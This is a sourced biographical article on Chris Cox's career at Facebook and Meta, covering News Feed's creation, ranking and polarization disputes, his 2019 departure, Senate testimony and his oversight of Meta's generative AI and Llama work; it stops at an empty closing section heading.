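# Chris Cox's career at Facebook and Meta

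## Stanford, early Facebook and News Feed, to 2014

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. He is in charge of what Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the company's other products do, and how they look and work. He joined as a software engineer in 2005, when Facebook was mostly a directory for students, and has worked there since, except for about a year in 2019 and 2020.

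Cox earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems from Stanford University in 2004. The program treats minds and computers as systems that work with symbols, so its students combine computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Cox concentrated on artificial intelligence, which had struck him as "the craziest and most expansive thing in the Stanford course reader". siliconindia's *8 Most Creative People in Business 2011* (2011) repeats the remark from a profile in the business magazine Fast Company. He stayed at Stanford for graduate work in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2005 he dropped out to join Facebook, where AI did not become part of his job again until 2023.

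His roommate, Ezra Callahan, was already at Facebook, but Cox at first passed on working there because he did not think it was serious enough. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s Chris Cox* (2012), a profile that draws on a 2008 interview, he changed his mind after talking to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder who ran engineering, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief technology officer. In Riptide's *Chris Cox*, a 2013 interview for an oral history of journalism and digital technology, Cox said they presented Facebook, which then had around 5 million users, as the start of a directory of everybody in the world. Each person would write their own entry and link it to people they really knew. Moskovitz and D'Angelo called this the social graph. They wanted to build on it with a publishing system called "feed", which would turn the home page into a living newspaper, and they asked Cox how he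 would help build it.

In its official biography, *Chris Cox*, Meta counts Cox as its thirteenth software engineer. This is consistent with Newcomb (2019), who put him among the first 15 engineering hires in *Facebook's Press for Privacy Pushes out Chief Product Officer Chris Cox*. Both figures count only engineers; the whole staff was larger, though still under 100 according to the Los Angeles Times. Facebook has given October 2005 as the start of his employment, but Cox remembers the interview taking place in November.

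### News Feed

Before September 2006, Facebook had no page where users could see what their friends had been doing. The home page showed little more than counts, such as the number of waiting friend requests. To find out what was new, users had to open friends' profiles one at a time and try to remember what had been there before. *How Facebook’s Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) covers a tenth-anniversary discussion among the team that created News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, recalled that users who put something on their profiles had no guarantee that anyone would see it. Ruchi Sanghvi, another member of the team, said the idea for News Feed came from watching people click from profile to profile.

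News Feed gathered that activity on each user's home page, which showed items such as a friend's new photo, a post on someone's wall or a changed relationship status. A companion feature, Mini-Feed, listed a person's recent activity on their profile. The work took about nine months. The first item Cox saw in his feed was a photo that Andrew Bosworth, a fellow engineer and now Meta's chief technology officer, had uploaded.

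Cox has described the first version of News Feed as a very simple stream of the site's activity on the home page, but some selection was planned from the beginning. Facebook applied for a patent on August 11, 2006, a few weeks before the launch, and received it in February 2010. *Dynamically providing a news feed about a user of a social network* (Zuckerberg, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2010) describes software that generates news items from a user's activities, restricts them to a permitted set of viewers, orders them and limits how many appear. A second application from the same day, with Bosworth as inventor, covered ways of measuring a user's "affinity" in a social network, which Facebook also mentioned when it explained its ranking in 2010.

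News Feed launched in the early hours of Tuesday, September 5, 2006, according to Teller, who covered it for Harvard's student newspaper, *The Crimson*. Users objected immediately. Cox heard from friends he had not spoken to in years, one of whom told him, "You just ruined something I really cherished". He later compared the experience to Stravinsky's at the premiere of *The Rite of Spring*, which set off a riot.

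At the 2016 discussion, he recalled that the team woke up to a group of more than a million members called "I Hate the News Feed, Turn It Off." Reports from the time give lower counts and suggest slower growth. Teller puts the leading protest group at 284,000 members on September 6. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* reports that the number had passed 500,000 when Facebook announced its changes. The Amherst Student's *Facebook's feeds cause privacy concerns* has the highest count, just over 740,000 for a group called Students Against Facebook News Feed. Facebook had 9 or 10 million users, so the largest group amounted to about 8 percent of them. That is close to Sanghvi's recollection that roughly a tenth of users threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site, although joining a group is much easier than leaving.

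The feed itself helped the protest grow. According to a Saylor Academy business textbook, whenever a student joined a protest group, News Feed showed this to the student's friends, with a link to join.

The protesters disliked how easy News Feed made it to see what their friends were doing, though it exposed almost nothing that had been hidden. InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes* pointed out at the time that the same information had always been on friends' profile pages. Someone who ended a relationship in August 2006 could expect a few close friends to notice over the following days, but in September everyone they were connected to might read about it that morning. Facebook employees were frustrated that people called this a privacy problem. Cox came closer to the users' view in his 2013 interview, when he said that privacy points to "a disconnect between what you expect and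 what happens online". He expected the disconnect to fade as people learned how the tools worked, as it had with caller ID.

Zuckerberg's first public answer, on the evening of the launch, began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you," and did not help. Three days later he apologized in an open letter ("We really messed this one up") and the company added a page of privacy settings. Facebook (2006) listed them in a press release. Users could now stop the feeds from reporting when they:

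- removed profile information or a relationship status
- posted on a wall or a discussion board
- commented on a note or photo
- added a friend
- left a group or network

Users could also remove the time stamps from Mini-Feed. Facebook said the feeds did not publish messages, "pokes", declined invitations, rejected friend requests, or whose profiles and photos a person had looked at.

These concessions were real but limited. Zuckerberg kept the design and gave users some control over their own part in it. Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* records that users could not switch the feeds off entirely. The contents of a blocked story could also still be seen on the profile. The protest's organizers nevertheless told the press that the settings met most of their basic complaints, according to the International Business Times.

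Facebook explained how it ordered the feed only in 2010, when its engineers presented a formula at the company's developer conference. It is of historical interest now, since Facebook later moved to far more complicated ranking by machine learning. The engineers called every interaction with an item an "edge": posting it, commenting on it, liking it. Each edge received a score, and an item's score was the sum over its edges:

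score of an edge = affinity × weight of the interaction type × recency

Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who had interacted, based on signals such as past messages and profile visits. Weight depended on the type of interaction, with a comment counting for more than a like. Recency shrank as the edge aged. Facebook did not publish its values, so the numbers in this example are invented. A close friend (affinity 0.9) posted a photo (weight 3) yesterday (recency 0.5), which gives 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35. An acquaintance (0.2) posted a status update (weight 2) a minute ago (1.0), which gives 0.4, so the photo ranks first. Then a good friend of the viewer (0.6) comments on the update (weight 2, recency 1.0), which adds 1.2 and raises its score to 1.6, above the photo. A post from someone the viewer hardly knew could therefore reach the top once closer friends interacted with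 it.

### Who built it

Meta's accounts of Cox's role in creating News Feed differ. Meta's *Management*, which collects its executives' biographies, says that Bosworth "created News Feed" and that Cox "helped build the first versions" of features including it. Cox's other official biography, which numbers him thirteenth, calls his role "instrumental". Fortune (2019) reported that Zuckerberg gave him the same credit when Cox left the company that year. These accounts settle little, because companies write biographies to flatter, and a chief executive paying tribute to a departing friend has no reason to divide credit precisely.

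Bosworth joined Facebook in January 2006, according to Meta's biography of him, but Moskovitz and D'Angelo were already asking job candidates about "feed" in the autumn of 2005. Cox also says the idea was around at the company before he joined. So Bosworth may have created the product in the sense of leading the work or writing much of it, but he cannot have originated the idea, and Cox does not claim to have done so either. In a talk to students at his old high school, covered in Better's *Facebook Chief Product Officer Chris Cox Offers Advice to New Trier Students*, Cox traced News Feed to Facebook's users, who had begun changing their profile pictures daily to tell people about their lives.

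The patent names eight inventors: Zuckerberg, Sanghvi, Bosworth, Cox, Aaron Sittig, Chris Hughes, Katie Geminder and Dan Corson. It is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for who deserves credit, because Facebook drew up the application before the launch, when nobody could know how much the credit would be worth. But it lists contributors to an invention and does not show who wrote the code. It omits Kang-Xing Jin, an engineer who by Ingram's account sat with Cox and Sanghvi around Zuckerberg's computer to watch the first reactions come in. It also omits Charlie Cheever, an early Facebook engineer who later founded the question-and-answer site Quora with D'Angelo. Later accounts of Cheever's career include News Feed among his projects, but Ingram's report of the anniversary discussion does not mention him, and the case for crediting him looks weaker than the case for the others.

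According to first-hand accounts, building News Feed was Cox's first job at Facebook. He belonged to the small team that worked on it up to the launch, and he was present when the complaints arrived. The accounts do not show that he was its sole or leading author, and they do not clearly show that Bosworth was.

### Human resources, product and the 2014 promotion

Zuckerberg next put Cox in charge of human resources, an odd assignment for an engineer. Cox was 25, which places the appointment between September 2007 and September 2008. The Los Angeles Times said the purpose was to win Silicon Valley's competition for talent and codify Facebook's "hacker culture". In a September 2019 talk, excerpted in South Park Commons' *From the Archive*, Cox said he took the job because people needed it done, he would learn a lot and it was temporary. Facebook could not tell its employees what its parental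 leave policy was. He met with everybody at the company, asked for their worst story, and heard about bad managers, people passed over for promotion without a word, and salaries the company had promised but not paid. He concluded that a company should learn to do HR well, with competent managers, and does not need to innovate in it.

Cox spoke to new employees at their Monday onboarding sessions for 13 years, continuing after he left the post, so he was one of the first executives most of them met. These talks contributed a good deal to his reputation as the keeper of the company's culture. The Los Angeles Times credited him with coining Facebook's mission, to make the world more open and connected, while Zuckerberg said in 2019 that Cox had helped to define it.

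Cox became vice president of product in 2008, according to Meta, or in 2009, according to a summary of a company proxy statement in Fintool's *Christopher Cox*. He built Facebook's first product management and design teams, and by 2012 he oversaw hundreds of engineers, designers and product managers. He and Zuckerberg developed a principle they called "social design", which held that new features should start from people, their friends and their interests, and only then turn to software.

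In practice, as he described it in 2013, this meant watching what users were already trying to do and building a tool for it. People were pasting web addresses into the box for status updates, so Facebook made links easier to share. The Like button that publishers could put on their own pages followed the same reasoning. The approach also produced failures, such as the "social readers" that Facebook had encouraged news organizations to build, which were apps that told a user's friends about every article the user opened. Cox said they "didn't work" because people tell their friends about an article they liked, not the last ten things they read. He said "we" throughout, so his account doesn't establish that he personally designed each of these products, but it does show what he was responsible for and how he reasoned about it.

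Privacy was Facebook's most contentious issue in these years, and the company had to accept a 20-year settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Chris Kelly, Facebook's former chief privacy officer, told the Los Angeles Times that Cox had restrained the company, making sure it did not push users to be more open than they wanted. Kelly was in a position to know, but he was a former colleague speaking for a friendly profile in the week before Facebook's stock went on sale.

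That sale, in May 2012, made Cox known outside the company. Facebook produced a 31-minute video for investors, and Fortune judged him its star, ahead of Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, in *A master pitchman takes the stage to humanize Facebook* (2012). Michael Pachter, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, said he had instantly liked Cox but could not recall a word he said. Cox later took over consumer marketing from Sandberg while still a vice president, and the new chief marketing officer, Gary Briggs, reported to him, according to Business Insider's *Facebook COO Sheryl Sandberg's Job Just Got A Little Smaller*. Sandberg kept the advertising business.

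Facebook promoted Cox to chief product officer in May 2014. He was largely doing the job already. He had run product for about five years and already reported to Zuckerberg, and the company did not reorganize any teams around the change. The promotion put him formally level with the other chiefs, and by March 2015 he was one of seven people on Facebook's list of executive officers. He did not take charge of Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger until 2018.

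## Chief product officer, the 2019 departure and the return

For about four years after his promotion in 2014, Cox ran the Facebook app, including News Feed. In May 2018 Zuckerberg split the company into three divisions, which Axios' *Facebook splits into three units, shuffles execs* (2018) lists as a "family of apps", new platforms and infrastructure, and central product services. Cox got the family of apps, which put him in charge of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to a report by the news site Recode quoted in Talking Biz News. One aim of the reorganization was to create bigger teams for user privacy, according to Gray's *Facebook Undergoes a Major Internal Reorganization* (2018). The company had recently disclosed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about tens of millions of users.

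### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, while Cox still ran only the Facebook app, Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would show more "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and fewer articles and videos from publishers. He cited research finding that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

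Internal documents show a second motive. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that employees feared people might eventually quit Facebook. The company measured the success of the new ranking in points. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and a post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 610. The scale, as Hagey and Horwitz describe it, did not distinguish between angry and kind comments.

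In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was now what spread. His example was a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and was losing some of it, so Peretti was not neutral, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook researchers also heard from a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative.

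Facebook replied that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, and that those in the United States had been growing for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, said people will find ways to exploit any such system and that Facebook had a team to catch them. Cox defended the change in *Testimony of Chris Cox* (2022), his written statement to a Senate committee. He wrote that it cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and cost the company billions of dollars in market value, but that Meta regarded it as a success because it improved people's experience.

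Time spent did fall, as Hagey and Horwitz also report. But this does not rebut the criticism, because Facebook was trying to increase comments and the number of people returning each day rather than time spent. In the company's own tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the count of daily users.

It is unclear how much of this was Cox's doing. He was the executive responsible for the app and later defended the result. But Hagey and Horwitz do not name him, and the best-documented refusal to fix the problem came while he was away from the company. In April 2020, Zuckerberg declined to extend the removal of a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare, if doing so would reduce interactions.

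### The dispute over polarization

Cox's internal work to make the site less divisive is better documented. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), another Wall Street Journal investigation, describes him as the champion of two efforts in 2017 and 2018. One, a task force called Common Ground, worked directly on polarization. The other, a set of "Integrity Teams", began with fake news, spam and clickbait and found that much of the bad behavior came from a small pool of extremely partisan users.

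According to a 2016 internal presentation, 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools. A 2018 slide read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." Common Ground proposed modest changes, such as letting moderators of a parenting group move an argument about vaccines into a temporary subgroup. The team ruled out trying to change anybody's beliefs, and it told the company that some of its own ideas were "antigrowth".

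In January 2017 Cox recruited Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, to lead the integrity team for News Feed. Uribe's team wanted to limit the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items affected the ranking far more than someone who interacted with 15, and some of the busiest accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The team's proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored.

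Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to sell cookies. Kaplan said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. He also called some efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", and he and others were concerned that several proposals would affect conservatives more than liberals. Uribe acknowledged that this was true in the United States but said the effect was reversed in other countries. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change with its weight cut by 80 percent. Uribe left within the year.

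People involved told Horwitz and Seetharaman that Cox had not won most of his fights over integrity ranking and Common Ground. This is the most direct evidence of where he stood, though it comes from unnamed sources who probably sympathized with him. In September 2018, four months after Cox took charge of the whole apps division, managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". The report does not establish whether Cox opposed that decision, accepted it or made it.

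Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020). He accused the Journal of building its story on a few rejected initiatives and ignoring dozens of changes that the research had informed. He listed independent fact-checking, limits on which groups Facebook recommended, and a safety and security staff of more than 35,000. He had a point about the overall picture. The Journal corrected a podcast on the same investigation, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), because an early version had wrongly said that executives took no steps at all. But Rosen's first example of an anti-polarization measure was the 2018 ranking change, which Facebook's data scientists had been criticizing internally for making political content worse.

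By March 2021 Cox was back at Facebook and defending the company. He and Pratiti Raychoudhury, the vice president of research, wrote a paper called "What We Know About Polarization" and posted it on the internal discussion forum. BuzzFeed News obtained it that month. Cox told employees in a webinar that the paper would prepare them to explain to relatives and friends over dinner why the public had the wrong idea about Facebook.

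The paper distinguishes issue polarization, where people move apart on a question such as taxes, from affective polarization, where they come to reject people on the other side. It treats only affective polarization as clearly harmful. Cox and Raychoudhury argued that research had not identified social media as a root cause of polarization, but said there was "lots more work to do" to understand its effects. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook called the paper "corporate gaslighting disguised as a research brief". The critic argued that Facebook was still a cause even if there were others, and that the paper left out what the company's own teams had found. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, answered that much of the peer-reviewed research contradicted the critics and that Facebook acknowledged a role in both causes and solutions.

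Daniel Kreiss, a scholar at the University of North Carolina, thought the paper was broadly in line with the published research but did not get Facebook "entirely off the hook". That seems right, because software can worsen a division it didn't cause. The paper therefore doesn't contradict the research Cox had supported in 2017 and 2018, but leaving that research out is harder to defend. Cox also told the webinar that groups were "on balance a positive, depolarizing force", but didn't mention the extremist groups that Facebook's recommendations had helped to grow. Later in 2021, an internal Facebook memo cited his paper for a narrower claim, that Facebook is not the "chief cause" of polarization.

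### The encryption plan and the departure

On March 6, 2019, Zuckerberg announced that he wanted to rebuild the company around private messaging. Facebook would extend end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, to all of its messaging services. WhatsApp already used it, and Messenger offered it as an option. Facebook would also connect the services, so that a person on one app could message a friend on another. Cox, as head of the four apps, would have managed that integration.

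The argument for the plan was that it would protect privacy. Reints (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, quotes Zuckerberg as expecting communication to move to encrypted services where people can be confident that their messages stay secure and "won't stick around forever". This kind of encryption protects people from criminals, governments and Facebook. Liedtke (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg envisions 'privacy-focused' Facebook transformation*, stressed that Facebook itself would be unable to read the messages.

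This was also the argument against encryption, because a company that cannot read messages cannot scan them for images of child abuse or notice that a sender is extorting somebody. It has to rely on users' reports and on outside signs such as how an account behaves. Zuckerberg conceded this in his announcement, which ProPublica's *Read Mark Zuckerberg’s Blog Post on His ‘Privacy-Focused Vision’ for Facebook* (2019) reproduces. He wrote that encryption also protects "the privacy of people doing bad things", and he named child exploitation, terrorism and extortion. In *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking*, Facebook promised to keep people safe "within the limits of what's possible in an encrypted service".

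Some critics thought the plan offered too little privacy. Meyer (2019), in *Why Zuckerberg’s ‘Privacy-Focused’ Vision for Facebook Is Not Entirely Pro-Privacy*, described the privacy it offered as limited. Encrypting a message hides its contents but does not by itself stop a company from recording who wrote to whom and when.

Cox gave notice on Monday, March 11, five days after the announcement, and Facebook made his departure public that Thursday. In a farewell post, he wrote that he was leaving "with great sadness" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook product chief Cox to exit*, 2019). He described the new direction in neutral, even friendly terms, as a platform that "balances expression, safety, security, and privacy", and added that "we will need leaders who are excited to see the new direction through".

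Reporters took that sentence as a sign that Cox was not excited himself. Abril (2019), in *Facebook's Loss of Product Chief Puts More Pressure on CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, was among them, and noted that other outlets had sources inside Facebook who called the privacy plan part of the reason he left. Axios' *Facebook, at crossroads, loses veteran execs* (2019) cites Mike Isaac of the New York Times, who had heard that both Cox and Chris Daniels, the head of WhatsApp, who left the same day, had issues with the plan. A BNN Bloomberg columnist (2019) wrote that Cox may simply have lacked the energy to lead such a large project. Another column, carried by Canal Meio, suggested that he might have waited more than two years to write his farewell. If so, he had been thinking about leaving well before Zuckerberg announced the plan.

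Cox very likely disagreed with the plan, since several newsrooms heard so independently and his own note also suggests it. His reasons are much less certain. He had spent two years on integrity work and may have objected to losing the ability to see abuse, but he did not write that. BuzzFeed News' *Two Executives Named Chris Are Leaving Facebook* cites a former employee who said several executives had scoffed at the idea in late 2018 because of what it would require of the products and the business model. That account does not establish what Cox thought.

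Zuckerberg did not replace him. The heads of the apps reported directly to Zuckerberg, and Javier Olivan, who ran central product services, took over the work of joining the apps. Many had regarded Cox as the company's third-ranking executive and a possible successor to Zuckerberg. His departure left the staff working on polarization without a senior ally, according to Horwitz and Seetharaman, and the Common Ground team disbanded.

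### The return

Cox worked on climate-related projects while he was away, according to his Aspen Ideas speaker biography. He returned to Facebook in June 2020, a few weeks after the Journal's report on polarization, with his old title and most of his old job. The Information reported that the heads of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger again reported to him, though they also kept working directly with Zuckerberg. Antonio Lucio, the chief marketing officer, also returned to reporting to Cox after reporting to Sandberg in his absence.

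By 2022 Cox was also overseeing the privacy teams, and he named messaging and privacy among the company's priorities. He was running the part of the company most affected by the plan, despite whatever he had disliked in 2019.

### The "serious times" memo

Meta's business was in trouble by mid-2022. Apple had made it harder for apps to track what people did elsewhere on their phones, which hurt Meta's ad targeting. TikTok was taking users' attention, and revenue growth had slowed sharply. *Facebook’s unlikely new public face* (Kahn, 2022) reports that by late July the share price was 56 percent below its peak of the previous September.

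At the end of June, Cox sent employees a memo on priorities for the second half of the year. The Verge's *Meta warns employees of ‘serious times’ in internal memo* (2022) quotes his warning that "we are in serious times here and the headwinds are fierce". A spokesperson confirmed the memo to CNBC, and NECN carried CNBC's report. B&T's *Meta Says There Are ‘Serious Times Ahead’ For Its Workers* lists the six areas of work Cox set out: the metaverse (Meta's term for shared virtual worlds), privacy, artificial intelligence, making money from the products, messaging, and Reels, the company's short videos.

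The memo published in The Daily Star's *Read Meta’s internal memo warning employees of ‘serious times’ ahead* included good news about Reels. Cox wrote that time spent on Reels had more than doubled in a year, and that 80 percent of the growth since March came from the Facebook app. Fortune (2022) reported that he wanted advertisements on Reels "as quickly as possible".

Reels depended on what Cox called a "discovery engine". Meta would use AI to pick posts a person might like from anywhere on Facebook and Instagram, rather than mainly from friends and followed accounts. Choosing from vastly more posts takes much more computing power. Cox wrote that Meta would need five times as many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, in its data centers by the end of the year. A Reuters report published by FBC News connected the push to competition with TikTok.

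This was somewhat inconsistent with the 2018 change, in which Facebook moved professional video down the feed on the grounds that watching it passively was bad for people, and accepted a loss of time spent. Four years later Cox reported a doubling of time spent on videos, many of them from strangers, as the brightest part of the company's results. Competition explains the shift well enough, but the shift makes his testimony that September, when he cited the 2018 change as proof of the company's priorities, less persuasive than it would have been in 2018.

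### The Senate hearing

On September 14, 2022, Cox testified under oath before the Senate Homeland Security Committee, alongside executives from YouTube, TikTok and Twitter, about whether social media companies design their products in ways that spread extremism. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, had testified that morning. He wrote in *Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland* (2022) that he had become increasingly concerned about the platforms' part in the growth of misinformation and extremism.

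Cox cited Meta's spending of about $5 billion on safety and security in 2021 and the more than 40,000 people working on it. He also cited a fall in hate speech to about 2 in every 10,000 views on Facebook, less than half the level of 18 months before. He denied that ranking aimed to keep people on the service or to show them enraging content.

The transcript is part of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Social Media's Impact on Homeland Security* (2023). Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman, asked Cox whether software that rewards engagement will inevitably promote extreme content before the company bans it, as had happened with the QAnon conspiracy theory. Cox did not answer the question, replying that Meta now banned QAnon.

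Rob Portman, the senior Republican, raised reports that Meta told its moderators to assume that a person in a sexual image was an adult when they could not tell the person's age. Cox said he understood that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of child abuse images in the United States, had asked Meta to concentrate on known images, but that he had not taken part in those conversations. Portman found this hard to believe and asked him to change the policy if the reports were true. Cox committed only to "getting into the details of the policy".

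Other senators got similar answers:

- Alex Padilla asked how many of the 40,000 safety staff worked on content in languages other than English. Cox described the company's fact-checkers, who worked in 60 countries, and offered to follow up on the number.
- Jon Ossoff asked whether Meta held medical data about Americans, after reports about its tracking software on hospital websites. Cox said not to his knowledge, and promised a full written answer.
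- James Lankford asked why Meta banned illegal activity but let people share information about entering the country illegally. Cox restated the ban on human trafficking and offered to follow up.

Portman also asked for support for a bill that would make large platforms share data with independent researchers. TikTok's Vanessa Pappas said her company would be happy to support it. Cox agreed that more transparency was good and said Meta was "committed to working with you on this", but he did not endorse the bill.

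Peters returned to how Meta builds its products. The company had just closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products at the design stage. Cox said the team had about 20 people and that their work had moved to other groups. Peters then asked whether safety affected employees' bonuses. Cox said safety measures were part of how Meta judged the health of a product, but did not say that anyone would lose money over a harmful product.

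Finally, Peters asked how many full-time engineers Meta had, and how many of them worked on safety and on product development. Cox answered that the total was "on the order of tens of thousands" and gave neither of the other figures. The headline of the TechCrunch report on the hearing, *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter dodge questions on social media* (Hatmaker, 2022), is harsh on all four companies. That is a little unfair on some points, since no executive remembers every staffing figure, but it is deserved here because Peters had sent the companies the question the Friday before the hearing.

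## How generative AI came under Cox, 2023–2025

Cox had named artificial intelligence as a priority in his 2022 memo, but the plans he described were mostly for choosing which posts to show. That November, Meta released its first widely noticed product in generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, describes the product, Galactica, a chatbot that Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, had trained on scientific texts. It cited papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta took it down after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later.

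### The GenAI group and FAIR

On February 27, 2023, Zuckerberg announced that Meta was combining its scattered generative AI teams into one product group. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead it and report to Cox, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. Zuckerberg wanted the group to start with creative tools, such as image filters and chat in WhatsApp, and develop "AI personas" later.

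In 2023, Al-Dahle ran the generative AI group and Cox was his boss (Fortune, 2023). Some reports wrongly said that Cox led the group himself. Meta's biography of Cox can give that impression, because it lists generative AI among the organizations he "leads".

Cox was a closely involved boss, though. Bosworth said that April that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending most of their time on the new team (Pringle, 2023, *Three of Meta's top execs*). Two years later, Cox said that building it up took almost all of his time.

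FAIR stayed in Bosworth's organization until January 2024, when Zuckerberg moved it to Cox's. Joelle Pineau, who ran the laboratory, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, then reported to Cox, as Al-Dahle already did. Cox explained the move in an internal note, which Heath published in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. In it, he called research essential to the long-term success of Meta's products and expected a more coherent research plan, with Llama, the company's family of language models, as "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the mental work a person can. Cox also wanted a simpler way to take new research through legal, policy and brand questions, a need that had been clear since Galactica.

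Zuckerberg told Heath that Bosworth had suggested the idea because the two executives were both spending time coordinating research plans, which one of them could do alone.

Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, overstated the change by calling it a merger. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*, Zuckerberg said only that Meta was bringing the two groups "closer together", and they kept separate leaders. The change of goal was more striking. Cox's note now presented AGI as the goal, whereas Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed it as "technobabble", as Kahn recalls.

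### Llama and open weights

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models on computers it controlled, and customers sent their questions there. Meta published Llama's weights as files that anyone could download, and it could not recall the copies. A law firm, for example, could run its own copy and train it further on its own documents without sending Meta any data.

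The first Llama came from FAIR, and Meta released it on the Friday before announcing the GenAI group, so it was not a product of Cox's organization. Researchers had to apply for access, but the full model leaked within weeks, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop it from spreading. So many developers wanted to use it that Meta's leaders held weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. In Goldman's account of the decision, which does not mention Cox, LeCun and Pineau argued for an open release and Zuckerberg made the decision.

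From then on the GenAI group was responsible for Meta's main releases:

- Llama 2, in July 2023, which was free for research and commercial use, with restrictions on companies that had more than 700 million monthly users
- Meta AI, an assistant that appeared first in the messaging apps, in September 2023
- 28 AI characters, launched at the same time, some of them played by celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner
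- Llama 3, in April and July 2024, whose largest version matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks
- AI Studio, which let users make chatbots of their own

Meta called the Llama models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, accused the company of "polluting" the term, because Llama's license restricted some uses and Meta did not disclose the training data. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, replied that nobody owned the term, and compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music. The critics had the stronger case. Google and Microsoft had already switched to "open weights", which describes what Llama's users got.

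### What the products were for

Cox began explaining the characters in public a few weeks after their launch. The Wall Street Journal's *How Meta Plans to Connect You to AI Friends* (2023) covers his October appearance at the newspaper's technology conference, where he discussed plans for users to connect with chatbots as well as with friends. In the Journal's *Q&A with Chris Cox on Meta's plans to incorporate generative AI* (2023), he discussed why Meta was giving chatbots personalities and how AI could improve group chats. One example was Snoop Dogg as a dungeon master, the player who runs a fantasy game. But at the conference he called helping businesses one of the most important near-term uses of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Advertisers Want Better AI Chatbots*.

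By March 2025 Cox was talking mostly about a single assistant. In *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025), a transcript of his conversation with an analyst at an investors' event, he described a free assistant that would learn what a person knew and cared about, as well as their reading level, and keep up a conversation with them for years. Making money from those conversations was not yet a priority. He expected revenue sooner from businesses, which were testing a version of Llama that answered their customers on WhatsApp. About 4 million advertisers were already using Meta's tools to write text or make images.

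Cox said Meta AI had 700 million monthly users, more than any other assistant. That measure is generous to a feature built into apps that billions of people already open. He gave a better one in the same conversation, when he said of Meta's camera glasses that the ultimate test of a product was whether people still used it four months after buying it. He reported healthy results on that test for the glasses but gave none for Meta AI.

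Cox still worked much as he had in the early days of Facebook, when he watched what users were trying to do and built tools for it. He gave the example of a surge in use in India on Valentine's Day, when people discovered that Meta AI could put them into a picture and started sending each other cards. They kept using the tool afterwards. He thought much of AI would develop this way, because people who are told that a chatbot understands everything still do not know what to do with it.

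He also asked the investors to be patient. He had been part of Stanford's AI laboratory when it built the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At the time, everybody expected self-driving cars within three to five years. He thought the subtle, "deeply human" parts of intelligence would take longer than mathematics.

### Training on public posts

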